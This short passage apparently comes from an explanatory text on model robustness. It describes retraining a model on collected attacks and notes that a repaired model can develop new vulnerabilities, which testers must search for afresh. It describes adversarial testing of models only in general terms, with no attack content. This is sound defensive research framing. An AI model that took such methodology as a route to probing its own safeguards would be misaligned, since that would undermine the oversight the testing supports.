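Retraining can produce a more lasting repair, but it can also create flaws that the original model did not have. He and colleagues collected attacks on the original model and retrained it once. They acknowledge that a single round cannot reveal vulnerabilities that appear only in the retrained model. Replaying the attacks that prompted a repair cannot reveal them either, so the tester has to search for new attacks on the repaired version.
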